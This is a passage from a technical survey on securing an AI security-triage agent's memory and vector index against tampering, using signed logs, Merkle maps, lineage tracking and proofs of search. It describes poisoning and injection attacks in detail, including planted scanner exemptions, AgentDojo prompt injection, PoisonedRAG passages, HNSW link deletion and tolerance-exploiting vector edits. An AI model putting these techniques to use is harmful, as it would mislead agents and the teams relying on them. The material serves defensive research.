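This rule matters when two analysts edit the same note at once. If both open version 2 and save changes, the log accepts the first save as version 3 and rejects the second because version 2 already has a successor. The second analyst has to look at version 3 before trying again. Without the rule, the log would contain two versions that both replace version 2, and the agent would have no sound way to choose between them. A dishonest log operator could still accept both, but a monitor would detect two leaves with the same predecessor.

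Each version of a note links only to the version before it, by including its hash. An agent that receives only version 1 therefore needs the rest of the log to tell whether that version has been replaced. In a small team, the agent's machine can keep its own copy of the log's leaves and a table of the latest version of each note.

### A signed map of the current notes

If the store is larger, or the agent cannot keep a copy of the log, the agent needs a proof of the current version. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), a paper on auditing logs and maps, explains that looking up values in a log is inefficient because the reader has to search it leaf by leaf. A verifiable map solves this by giving each key a fixed place in a Merkle tree.

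The key for the scanner note could be the SHA-256 hash of its identifier, scanner-exemption-01. Each of the hash's 256 bits gives one turn on the way down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The leaf at the end holds the hash of the note's current version. When the scanner moves, the operator replaces the value in that leaf, recomputes the hashes above it and signs the new root.

Such a tree has 2<sup>256</sup> leaves, far more than anyone could store, but nearly all of them are empty. Let d(0) be the hash of an empty leaf. An empty branch one level higher has the hash

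d(1) = H(d(0) || d(0))

and in general

d(k+1) = H(d(k) || d(k))

The software calculates these 256 values once and reuses them for every empty branch, so it needs to store only the branches that contain notes. This design is called a sparse Merkle tree.

A proof for the scanner note needs one neighbouring hash at each of the 256 levels, but the agent can supply the hashes for empty branches itself. In a map of 5,000 notes, only about 13 neighbours are non-empty, so the proof is about as short as one from an ordinary log. If the server sends version 1 of the note, the agent's calculation produces the wrong root.

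The map can also prove that a note does not exist. The server shows that the leaf for the note's key is empty, and the agent checks this in the same way. According to *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for changing how browsers trust website certificates, Laurie and Kasper suggested sparse Merkle trees so that a browser could confirm that nobody had revoked a certificate. An agent could use the same kind of proof to confirm that a team had withdrawn an exemption.

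A valid proof shows what the operator put in the map, which may not be what the analysts wrote. An operator could sign a map that still lists the scanner's old address even though the log contains the new one. Google's Trillian software addresses this with a log-backed map. *VAMS* (2018), which presents a system for auditing access to confidential data, describes Trillian as having three parts: a log of every change, a map built from those changes, and a log of the map's signed roots. An auditor replays the changes, rebuilds the map and compares its roots with the signed ones. The agent then needs to check only that the root it received is in the log of roots that the auditor checks.

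An old map root also remains valid, so the agent needs the same age limit as for checkpoints. During a long investigation, an analyst might also withdraw a note after the agent has read it but before the agent acts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* cites the Planfence system, which handles this problem for saved plans. Before a protected action, Planfence compares the records that the plan depends on with their latest versions. A triage agent could likewise look up the scanner note again just before closing the alert.

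### Relevant notes that never arrive

A dishonest server can also mislead the agent by withholding relevant notes, even if it sends nothing false. Suppose the store contains a general note that port scans from the server network are usually harmless, and another note that 10.2.0.41 showed signs of compromise yesterday. If the server returns only the general note, that note passes every check, and the agent has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

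Proofs of completeness work when the agent can state exactly what it is looking for. The team could add a second map from each host address to a hash of the full list of current notes about that host. When an alert mentions 10.2.0.41, the agent requests the list for that address and checks its hash against the map. If the server leaves out the warning, the hashes won't match.

Hashed keys do not help with a range of addresses, because hashing scatters neighbouring addresses across the tree. A tree that keeps its keys in order can handle ranges. *Dynamic Merkle B-tree with Efficient Proofs* (2020) describes one that can prove that a key is present or absent, or that a range is complete. To prove absence, the server shows two adjacent keys, one below the missing key and one above it. If 10.2.0.20 and 10.2.0.57 are adjacent, the tree has no entry for 10.2.0.41.

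Most agents find notes by similarity of meaning, but it is much harder to prove that a server returned the true nearest neighbours than to prove that it answered an exact lookup correctly. For now, an agent can use similarity search for general guidance and an exact lookup for every host, account and file hash in the alert. An exact lookup of a machine's address would still miss a warning filed under its hostname.

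### MemLineage

An outsider's text can pass all these checks if the agent turns it into a note. Suppose an outsider writes on a web page that a vendor's new scanner runs on 10.2.0.41. The agent reads the page, summarises it, and saves the summary signed with its own key. The signature is valid, the log contains the entry, and no newer entry replaces it.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system designed for this case. Like the read path above, it verifies each entry's signature and its inclusion in a Merkle log. It also links each new entry to the earlier entries that were in the agent's context when the agent wrote it. These links form a graph of how memories derive from one another, and each has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the older entry influenced the newer one.

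Every entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A derived entry takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly:

trust(c) = the maximum of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w is the weight of the link and τ is a threshold that the team chooses. The web page has level 3, so the agent's summary of it also gets level 3, and so does a summary of that summary. The system writes the level into the prompt next to each entry. When the agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending money, a separate gate checks the levels and can block it. The agent may still use the entry to answer questions. In a security operations centre, the team would have to classify closing an alert as a sensitive action.

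Ouyang and Hou first tested the design with a scripted agent in place of a language model, so each result is a fixed outcome rather than a rate.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds an entry under an unregistered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Attacker's text arrives by a permitted route and the system signs it with the agent's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
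| Agent summarises an attacker's text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

Signatures plus logging stopped one of the three attack families. They failed to stop the other two because those attacks used entries with valid signatures from a trusted key.

The next tests used a live model, OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex, on six cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The cases combined three banking tasks with two attack goals. The attack succeeded in one of the six cases with no defence, and adding signatures made no difference. Ouyang and Hou then made the agent more vulnerable by having it treat records in tool output as trusted instructions, and the attack succeeded in all six cases with or without signatures. With MemLineage's gate, no attack succeeded in either test.

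Blocking a payment does not complete the user's task. In the gullible setup, the agent finished two of six tasks when the gate only blocked payments, the same number as with no defence. It finished four when the gate could replace the attacker's account number or amount with the correct one from a trusted bill. The benchmark's task data supplied the correct values, so a real system would need an authenticated source for them. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these results provide evidence about the gate but little about the log.

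Another live test did include memory. In one session the system summarised an outside document, and in a later session the agent retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, but with only 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

Checking and writing entries both take far less time than a language model needs to respond. Verifying one entry took a median of 82 microseconds, nearly all of it spent on the signature, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 718 microseconds. At that speed, verifying 5,000 entries would take less than half a second. Writing an entry took 214 microseconds.

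Generating inclusion proofs scaled less well, taking 16.4 microseconds in a log of 16 entries and 298.7 in a log of 256. Ouyang and Hou attribute the growth to the depth of the tree, but the depth only doubled while the time rose eighteenfold, so the program probably does work proportional to the log's size. If the trend continued, a proof in a log of 5,000 entries would take about 6 milliseconds, which is still acceptable for a triage agent. Storing proofs or tree hashes would avoid most of that time.

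MemLineage's main weakness is that it depends on identifying what influenced each entry. If it finds no parent with a weight above the threshold, it treats the entry as trusted. In one test with a threshold of 0.3, it missed an external parent with a weight of 0.2. Long chains can also cause it to miss external influence. When Ouyang and Hou assumed weights that started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, the external label disappeared at the fifth link, where the weight was about 0.22.

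The simplest setting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which prevents this kind of dilution. But a triage agent reads emails and threat reports all day, so much of what it wrote would probably be labelled as external. A stricter mode blocks sensitive actions based on any memory without recorded parents, even if the memory is a legitimate instruction that a user wrote directly. The genuine scanner note is such an instruction, so the agent could not close an alert based on it until somebody confirmed the note.

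MemLineage also leaves open whether an entry is still current. It deletes an entry by adding a tombstone to the log, but the original leaf remains and its inclusion proof still works. The published read path doesn't check for tombstones, so software that followed only that path would accept a deleted entry if the database returned it.

### MutMem and signed changes of weight

Some memory systems give each entry a weight that affects how often the agent retrieves it, so an intruder can suppress a note without changing its text. If the intruder lowers the weight of the warning about 10.2.0.41, the warning's content hash and signature still match, but the agent may never see it.

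Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, describes a way to sign such changes. In Saidi's memory system, weights range from 0.1 to 3.0, and the system adjusts them according to whether a memory proved useful:

w′ = w × exp(0.2 × tanh(s))

where w is the old weight, w′ is the new one and s is the number of good outcomes minus the number of bad ones. The system keeps the result within the permitted range. A memory with a weight of 1.000 and one good outcome moves to 1.165. The lower limit of 0.1 means that bad outcomes make a memory rarer but never remove it.

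The system signs a statement for each change that lists the organisation, the memory, the old and new weights, and the hash of a record that authorises the change. It also adds the change to a hash chain for that memory. The database allows only one first change per memory and one successor to each change, so the chain cannot fork. A verifier follows the chain to its end and compares the last weight with the one the system is using.

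In Saidi's tests, the database rejected all seven kinds of unauthorised change, including a fork and a signature copied from another memory. Saidi then tampered with the stored data in four ways, and the verifier detected each one. Across 20 measured changes, the median time for the whole database transaction on one machine was 4.865 milliseconds. Each change added 966 bytes, not counting database indexes, or about 7 MB a year at 20 changes a day. Saidi did not measure an unsigned version, so the overhead of the cryptography alone is unknown.

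A database superuser, an administrator with unlimited rights, can bypass the database's rules and write anything. The superuser cannot forge the system's signature without its key, so a verifier with a trusted copy of the public key would detect an altered change. But Saidi acknowledges that a false history could pass verification if the superuser can also replace the keys and other reference values the verifier relies on. The superuser may also be able to delete the newest changes, along with the records that refer to them, without forging a signature. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an agent may use, has a similar limit, so it lets operators export the latest hash of its audit table to a locked bucket or a transparency log.

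*MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), the successor paper, defines a file format that lets an outsider verify a set of search results without access to the database. The outsider must get the trusted master key's fingerprint separately, because a key supplied with the evidence cannot prove its own authenticity. A bundle with r results must contain 13 + 5r records. Verification fails if somebody removes or reorders a result after the system has signed the bundle. Successful verification does not show whether the search should have found another result.

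Two verifiers, one in JavaScript and one in Python, returned the expected answer and reason in all 72 test cases. This is good evidence that the format is precise enough for others to implement. The paper contains no new measurements of MutMem's speed or resistance to poisoning. Saidi, an independent researcher, is the only author of both papers, and no outside team has repeated the experiments.

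### Labels in place of deletion

When a team suspects that an entry is poisoned, MutMem keeps the entry and adds a signed label, such as "poison suspect", "poison likely" or "poison refuted". Deleting the entry would destroy evidence and make a mistake hard to undo. Each label is bound to the hash of the entry's content and to the previous label, so nobody can remove it or move it to another entry without breaking the chain. The search then treats labelled entries as untrusted.

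Saidi tested the labels with material from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages written to make a system give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. The test used 100 target questions with five planted passages each. The labels reduced the number of questions with at least one planted passage in the top five search results from 94 to zero. The share of correct answers under attack rose from 40% to 65%. On questions without planted passages, it fell from 71% to 68%, a difference small enough to be chance.

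The detector that assigned the labels looks for several passages from one session that begin with the same unusual question. It marked all 500 planted passages and only 4 of 18,808 legitimate ones. But Saidi had tuned it on the same 100 questions, so the result shows that labels work once the right entries have them, not how well the detector would recognise an unfamiliar attack. The detector would leave a single false scanner note from a stolen account unlabelled, because one note would not form a cluster.

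A language model judged the answers. Saidi then reviewed 200 answers from a related run without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 193. Saidi marked the other seven correct, while the model had marked them wrong. Saidi says no outside reviewer was available and does not present the review as independent validation. The count of planted passages in the search results is the stronger finding because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the answers.

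In a security team, an analyst would more often add the label. After discovering that 10.2.0.41 is not a scanner, the analyst appends "poison confirmed" to the false note. The agent then stops relying on the note, but investigators can still read it. An intruder could also label a genuine warning as poison, so adding a label must require as much authority as writing an exemption. The agent must also see the newest label. A signed map could prove that a label is the newest if the map's values covered labels as well as text.

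### What the log proves about a false note

As Saidi writes, "Integrity is not truth." Suppose somebody with an analyst's stolen password and signing key writes the note about 10.2.0.41 through the normal interface. The agent can use the log to prove that the holder of that key signed this exact text, that it was logged at a certain position, and that nobody has changed it since. With a map, the agent can also prove that the note is the current version. All of these proofs are valid, but the attacker still controls the machine.

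*SMSR* (2026), a defence for agent memory, attaches a keyed code to each entry when an authorised writer saves it. In tests on 15 business scenarios, this stopped every attack that inserted an entry without a valid code. It could not stop an attacker who persuaded the agent to save a malicious entry itself, since the agent's own entries get valid codes. For that case, SMSR has the agent decide several times with different random selections of memories and takes the majority verdict. In 150 trials, such an attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without the defence and 5.3% with it. Voting helps when most of the relevant memories are sound, but an agent may have only one note about a given scanner, with no others to outvote it if it is false.

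A separate log of the agent's actions can expose some false memories about what it has done. For example, a planted memory might claim that the agent has already compared 10.2.0.41 with the asset inventory and can skip that step. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) accepts such a claim only if it is confirmed by a hash-chained log of the safety steps that actually ran, protected by a key that the attacker does not have. If the log contains no inventory check, the agent has to perform it. This works because the system can observe what the agent does. It has no comparable record of which machine is the scanner, so the agent or a monitor must get that fact from the inventory or the network team.

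Once somebody finds the lie, investigators can use the log to find everything else that the same key signed. If the system also recorded derivations, as MemLineage does, they can find later memories that the agent based on the note. Those memories will also need repair.

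## Tying a vector index to a committed version

An intruder can hide the team's warning about 10.2.0.41 without changing its text. If the intruder replaces the warning's embedding in the vector index with that of a note about printer maintenance, a query about port scans will no longer retrieve the warning. The warning's text still matches its hash in the log, as does the text of every note the agent receives.

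The intruder could also make a genuine note rank higher by moving its embedding closer to likely queries. For example, they could push "port scans from the server network are usually harmless" to the top of the results.

### How an index buries intact text

Many indexes contain more than vectors. A common type called HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the query. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch, Elasticsearch and MongoDB use HNSW, and a search scores only the documents it reaches. If an intruder deletes every link that leads to the warning, searches will miss it even though its text and vector are intact.

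Ordinary updates can have the same effect. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) explains that when a program replaces an old entry with a new one, some of the old entry's neighbours can lose their last incoming link and become unreachable. This happened in a test that repeatedly deleted 5% of a dataset and reinserted the same data. A missing note therefore doesn't prove an attack. After an update, a team can find unreachable notes by searching for each note's own vector and listing the notes that the search doesn't return.

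*Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) describes attacks on two systems that index documents as a knowledge graph, a network of the people, places and things the documents mention. They also store extra data such as summaries and importance scores. The attacker could edit this extra data but not the documents, and had a representative set of users' questions. In one system, changing 49 of 311,419 items turned correct answers into wrong ones for 94% of the targeted questions. The questions came from a Wikipedia benchmark rather than security work, but the result shows that an intruder may need to change only a tiny part of an index.

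Added vectors can also push intact entries down the search results. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grouped stored vectors into clusters and inserted malicious ones near the centre of each cluster. Almost no real vectors lie there, but the centre is close to many queries. With about 1% of vectors added, malicious ones appeared in roughly 80% of top-ten results. The attacker did not need to know what users would ask, and could hide the vectors in a public dataset with ready-made embeddings.

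A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a body of data so that anyone holding it can detect later changes. A commitment to an index can help to support three separate claims:

- The stored vectors and links have not changed since the team made the commitment.
- Each vector is the embedding of the text it belongs to.
- The search results are what the agreed search procedure returns on the committed index.

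If an index were committed after an import like the one Li and colleagues describe, the commitment would also preserve the malicious vectors. The index would be unchanged and its results would be computed correctly from it, but some of its vectors would not match their text.

### Committing to a whole index

To commit to an index, the team first saves a snapshot, meaning a preserved copy of the whole index at one moment. It then does the following:

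1. It builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per entry. Each leaf contains the note's identifier, the hash of its text and the exact bytes of its vector.
2. It hashes the rest of the index, such as the links between vectors.
3. It writes both values into a small file, called a manifest, together with the settings that produced the index.
4. It adds the manifest's hash to the transparency log as a new entry and keeps the manifest and the snapshot.

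The settings should include the embedding model and its version, the longest text the model accepts, the rules for splitting documents into chunks, and the index type, parameters and software version. A long runbook usually becomes several chunks, each with its own vector. If a change to the splitting rules moves a boundary, the sentence "never close alerts from this host automatically" could end up in a different chunk from the host's name, and the agent might retrieve only one of the two chunks.

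The manifest should also record which log entries the index covers. If the index covers the first eight and an analyst adds a ninth, the agent can tell that similarity search will miss the new entry, and can read it directly until the team updates the index.

The vectors for 5,000 notes, with 384 numbers per vector, take up about 7.7 MB, so an ordinary computer can check their hash in a fraction of a second. Products do not seem to offer this check. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven vector stores, including Qdrant, Pinecone, Chroma and pgvector, and found no built-in way to verify that stored vectors were intact, though operators can add their own.

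Wanger proposes VectorPin, a scheme that signs each vector separately. Each signature covers a hash of the text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. The verifier reports a changed vector, a changed text and an unexpected model as different errors, so a team can treat a changed vector as a possible attack and a changed text as a possible synchronisation problem. Including the note's identifier in the signed data is optional. Without it, somebody could copy a vector, its text and its signature to another record, where they would still verify.

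Signatures on individual vectors do not reveal deleted entries or missing links, so they complement a commitment to the whole index. Wanger also points out that an attacker who controls the signing step can get a valid signature for a malicious vector.

An auditor can easily hash a saved index but may not be able to rebuild the same index from the notes. HNSW construction normally involves random choices, and the result can depend on insertion order. The vectors may also differ slightly between machines. *Valori* (Gudur, 2025) compared the output of the same model and code on a Windows PC and a MacBook, and all five vector components it reports had different bits on the two machines.

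Gudur's system converts incoming vectors to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied decimal point, and removes the random choices from HNSW construction. The same vectors and commands should then produce the same index on any machine. To test this, Gudur built an index of 10,000 vectors on one machine, copied the snapshot to another and found the same hash. This shows that the copy loaded correctly, but not that an independent rebuild would match. The conversion lost little accuracy, since the system's top-ten results overlapped 99.8% with those of an ordinary index. However, it cannot remove every difference between embeddings, because two nearly equal numbers can still round to different values.

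### Why an approximate match is not enough

An auditor can check whether the warning's vector encodes its text by recomputing the embedding and comparing the two vectors. Requiring an exact match would raise false alarms, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order can change with the processor, the number of texts processed together and the number of threads.

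The obvious remedy is to accept a stored vector if it is close enough to the recomputed one. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) calculates what an attacker who can choose the stored vectors gains from this tolerance. The paper mainly covers signed packages of text and vectors for offline devices, but the same problem arises in any vector database.

Retrieval systems often compare texts by the angle between their vectors, where a smaller angle means a closer match. Suppose a query about port scans from 10.2.0.41 is 30° from the warning and 34° from the harmless general note. The warning then ranks first by 4°.

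Auditors usually express the tolerance as a cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. A tolerance of 0.999 allows a stored vector to differ from the recomputed one by up to 2.56°. The attacker can use this to bring the general note's vector to within 31.44° of the query, but the warning still ranks first. A tolerance of 0.99 allows 8.11°, so the attacker can bring the general note to within 25.89° and rank it above the warning while still passing the audit.

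Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the general rule the margin law. For queries where the right entry ranks first:

hijack rate = the share of queries with m(q) < α

Here m(q) is the margin for query q, and α is the angle the audit tolerates. If five typical queries have margins of 0.5°, 2°, 4°, 7° and 12°, a tolerance of 2.56° exposes two of them and a tolerance of 8.11° exposes four. An attacker who can also turn the warning's vector away from the query needs a margin of less than 2α, so a tolerance of 2.56° would also expose the 4° query.

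The law describes an attacker who knows the query and picks the closest competing entry. It also counts each query separately, so one altered index might not hijack all of them. But a team can calculate the rate from its own notes and old queries, without running an attack.

Real margins were small. In a test of 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages with the embedding model BGE-M3, a tolerance of 0.999 exposed 24.6% of the questions and 0.99 exposed 74.9%. An attacker who knew which passage to displace, but not the exact wording of the question, could hijack 4.5% of the questions at 0.999 and 21.7% at 0.99. Security notes written from a template may have even smaller margins, because notes about different scanners can be identical except for the address.

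A very tight tolerance works only if the auditor's calculation closely matches the original. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, results from x86 and ARM processors differed by at most 0.04°. At that tolerance, up to 5.5% of queries were exposed in the five collections tested, mostly because of exact copies of the right document. Excluding those copies, at most 1.2% were exposed.

The differences are much larger on devices that use 8-bit arithmetic to save time. For one small model, accepting 99.9% of honest vectors required a tolerance of 25.3°, which exposed at least 98% of queries. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried an attack within that tolerance on a Raspberry Pi running a local language model. They added a note saying that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector that placed it in the top three results. The share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

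### Checking the codes in a compressed index

Databases often compress vectors, so an approximate audit must allow even larger differences. Product quantisation, a common method, splits a vector into blocks and replaces each block with the number of the most similar pattern in a codebook. A vector of 384 numbers might become 48 blocks of eight, each stored as a code from 0 to 255. That takes 48 bytes instead of 1,536, but the vector reconstructed from the codes only approximates the original.

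Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each storage format just high enough to accept every honest vector and then applied the margin law. The ranges below cover five collections and two embedding models.

| Storage format | Largest honest difference | Queries exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit numbers | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
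| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| One bit per number | 41–47° | 100% |

They also attacked an index of 57,638 finance documents, built with the open-source vector search library FAISS and compressed with product quantisation. For each of 60 queries, they took a document that ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score, staying within the audit's tolerance of about 38°. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the chosen document ranked first for 25% of the queries.

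The margin law gave 100% exposure for this index, but it assumes the attacker can turn a vector freely. The real attacker had to use patterns from the codebook, started with a lower-ranked document and used a simple search for good codes. A better attack might succeed more often.

Comparing codes instead of reconstructed vectors closed the gap. The verifier works as follows:

1. It computes the embedding from the text and converts it to codes with a trusted copy of the codebook.
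2. If one pattern is clearly the best match for a block, the stored code must be that pattern's number.
3. If two patterns match almost equally well, so that rounding could have tipped an honest machine either way, it accepts either code.
4. It replaces every accepted code with its own, so the attacker gains nothing from the ambiguous blocks.

This verifier detected all 60 altered vectors. After Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much allowance to make for rounding, it also accepted every unaltered vector in tests on a desktop, a Mac laptop and a Raspberry Pi. Coarse compression makes exact matches more likely, because tiny differences rarely change which pattern is closest. With product quantisation, at least 99.995% of unaltered vectors matched exactly without any allowance, compared with about 91% for BGE-M3 with 8-bit storage.

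The verifier could overwrite all the codes without comparing them first. Retrieval would be just as safe, but the team would not find out about any tampering.

The method depends on a trusted embedding model and codebook. If the attacker also supplies the codebook, the codes can match while the patterns behind them are wrong. The manifest therefore needs a hash of the codebook, and the auditor should not get it from the party under audit. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only flat indexes, in which a search scores every entry. The links in an HNSW index do not follow from the text alone, so this method cannot verify them.

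The slowest step is recomputing the embeddings. On the Mac laptop's processor, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 took 277 seconds to embed 57,638 documents, while the larger BGE-M3 took 966 seconds to embed 5,000. A team with 5,000 notes could check them all in about half a minute with the small model or a quarter of an hour with the larger one. It could also build the index from the text and discard any vectors from elsewhere.

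### Repeating a search

Even with a correct index, whoever runs the search can leave out a warning or answer from an older copy. An auditor with access to the whole index can rerun the search on the committed snapshot and compare the results. The agent must have saved the index version and the query's vector, because recomputing the vector might change the order of two results with similar scores.

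With 5,000 notes, the auditor can compare the query with every vector. At 384 numbers per vector, that takes about 1.9 million multiplications, or a few milliseconds. A store of this size does not really need HNSW, and a flat index avoids the problem of unreachable notes.

An outside customer may not be allowed to repeat the search. Suppose a managed security provider keeps notes from many customers in one index, and one customer wants to know why the agent never saw the warning about 10.2.0.41. The provider cannot hand over the other customers' notes, but it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used.

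### V3DB's fixed-shape index

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector database that produces such proofs when somebody challenges a result. Its index, called IVF-PQ, sorts vectors into lists, each with a centre. A search scores only the vectors in the lists whose centres are nearest to the query, using product quantisation to score them quickly.

The proof system requires every step of the calculation to be fixed in advance, but ordinary lists have different lengths. V3DB therefore gives every list the same number of slots. If a list is too full, the software moves some of its vectors to nearby lists with space, and marks unused slots as empty. For a test set of one million image descriptors, one configuration had 8,192 lists of 256 slots, and each search scanned 64 lists. The software moved 9,165 vectors, with almost no effect on accuracy.

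The commitment to each snapshot has two parts:

- The first is a Merkle root that covers the lists. The software hashes each slot with its position, its contents and whether it is empty, and combines the slots of a list into a list root. It then hashes each list root with the list's centre and combines the results into one root.
- The second is a hash of the codebooks, which usually stay the same when entries change.

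To answer a query, the service calculates the distance to every list centre and chooses the nearest lists. It then prepares tables of distances to the codebook patterns, uses them to score every slot in those lists and returns the best results. If the client challenges the answer, the service generates a proof that these steps, applied to the committed snapshot, give exactly the results it returned. The client checks the proof with only the commitment, the query vector and the results.

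Sorting is expensive inside such a proof, so the service sorts the scores outside it and proves that the sorted list contains the same values. For scores x and their sorted version y, the proof checks that

(r − x<sub>1</sub>)(r − x<sub>2</sub>)…(r − x<sub>n</sub>) = (r − y<sub>1</sub>)(r − y<sub>2</sub>)…(r − y<sub>n</sub>)

for a random number r. If the service had dropped or changed a score, the two products would almost certainly differ. A few comparisons then confirm that the returned results are in order and that no other score is better.

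This and a similar shortcut for table lookups account for V3DB's largest reported speed-up, 22-fold. On an index with 65,536 slots and 256 numbers per vector, the time to produce a proof fell from 527 seconds to 24. Producing the proof still took 447 GiB of memory on a server with 256 processor cores. A smaller index with 8,192 slots and 128 numbers per vector, large enough for the team's 5,000 notes, took 0.8 seconds and 11 GiB. The client could check any of these proofs in about a hundredth of a second.

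### What a valid proof leaves open

A V3DB proof refers to one commitment but does not show that this commitment is current. A provider could answer from last month's snapshot, which did not yet contain the warning, and give the customer a valid proof for that snapshot's commitment. Qiu and colleagues leave this problem to the surrounding application and suggest signed bulletins or a transparency log.

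With a log, the provider would add an entry for every new index version. The agent would find the newest entry under a recent checkpoint with enough cosignatures, and reject results that refer to any other version. The agent has to check this when it receives the results, because a proof that arrives during a dispute is too late to keep the alert open.

V3DB also does not prove that the query vector matches the agent's question or that the stored vectors match their texts. The payload in each slot should include the note's content hash, so the proof identifies the exact text, not just a record number. The provider can also refuse to produce a proof, so a contract should define what a refusal means.

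### Atlas and proofs for HNSW

*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces similar proofs for HNSW, which is harder because each step of the search depends on the one before. It limits the number of steps and rearranges the search so that each step has the same form. It also does the work that depends on database size once, when it prepares the index. The computation needed for each proof then depends mainly on the length of the search and the number of values in a vector.

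The table compares the two systems on collections of image descriptors. The accuracy column shows how often the true nearest vector ranked first.

| System | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Accuracy | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, faster settings | 1 million | 128 | 45% | 6.4 s |
| V3DB, more accurate settings | 1 million | 128 | 50% | 29.2 s |
| V3DB, faster settings | 1 million | 960 | 15% | 13.4 s |
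| V3DB, more accurate settings | 1 million | 960 | 19% | 263.9 s |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | Over 90% | 0.8 s |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | Over 90% | 2.0 s |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | Over 90% | 36.7 s |

The accuracy figures matter because a proof can be valid even when the search result is poor. If V3DB's approximate search misses the warning, the proof confirms only that the search was run correctly. The table may make V3DB look less accurate than it is. With the more accurate settings and 128 numbers per vector, the true nearest vector was among the top 100 results for 96% of queries, although an agent usually reads only a handful of notes.

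Atlas was more accurate than V3DB in every test. With 128 numbers per vector it was also faster, but with 960 it took almost three times as long as V3DB's faster settings, which ranked the true nearest vector first for only 15% of queries. The Atlas tests ran on a different server, with 96 cores. Avramov and colleagues also compared Atlas with *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another system for HNSW. On one processor thread, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. In August, *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented another proof system, this one for an index that sorts vectors into lists but does not compress them.

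Text search is slower than the fastest figures indicate. In a question-answering test, Atlas took 13.3 seconds per query with its most accurate settings. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

Atlas does not prove that the index was well built. If someone deletes every link to the warning before the provider commits to the index, a correctly run search will miss the warning and its proof will still be valid. A team that changes its notes 20 times a day would also have to repeat at least part of the work of preparing the index for each new version.

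### How often to run each check

The search program can check for changes on every query with little computation. It can hash the whole index at load time and compare the result with the log. For each query, it then only needs to confirm that the version in memory is still the current one. An intruder who can alter the program's memory could evade this check, so the team should rehash the copy in memory periodically and run the search on a machine that the database administrator does not control.

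A team should check that a vector matches its text whenever somebody adds or changes a note, and check the whole store every night. Random samples are a poor substitute for the full nightly check. If an intruder has altered one vector out of 5,000, a nightly sample of 50 has a 1% chance of including it, so the team would take 100 days on average to find it. Samples are better at finding widespread damage, such as an import in which a tenth of the vectors are wrong.

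Repeating the searches for every alert the agent closes is practical if the store is small and the auditor may read it. A larger team could repeat a random sample, chosen after the agent has closed the alerts so that a dishonest operator cannot know in advance which searches will be checked and answer only those correctly.

Zero-knowledge proofs are best kept for disputes with an outside provider. If an agent handled a thousand alerts a day and ran five searches for each, proving every search at 13.3 seconds apiece would occupy a server for more than 18 hours a day. To request a proof later, the customer has to save the query vector, the results and the index commitment for every closed alert, and the provider has to keep the matching snapshot for as long as the contract allows a challenge.

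## Versions and snapshots: how an earlier state is kept

To undo a change to the scanner note, the team needs the old text and the other data the agent used with it. Stores keep earlier states in three main ways:

- **Full copies.** The store copies everything at intervals, such as every night. To go back, the team loads one of the copies.
- **Copy-on-write versions.** The store never changes data in place. It writes the changed part to a new location and creates a version that points to the new part and to the old parts that stayed the same. To go back, it uses an older version's list of parts.
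- **An event log with snapshots.** The store records every change in order and occasionally saves a snapshot. To go back, it loads the last snapshot before the chosen moment and replays the changes from there.

### Storage and restore time

Suppose the team has 5,000 notes, each with 2,000 bytes of text and a vector of 384 numbers. The text takes up 10 MB and the vectors 7.7 MB, so the store is 17.7 MB. Analysts rewrite 20 notes a day, which produces about 71 KB of new data.

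| Method | Storage after a year | Work needed to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy every night | 6.5 GB | Load 17.7 MB |
| Copy-on-write version every night | 44 MB | Switch to an older version |
| Event log with one snapshot at the start | 44 MB | Load 17.7 MB and replay up to 7,300 changes |
| Event log with monthly snapshots | 240 MB | Load 17.7 MB and replay up to 620 changes |

Real copy-on-write stores need more space than this because they copy whole blocks or files, not single notes.

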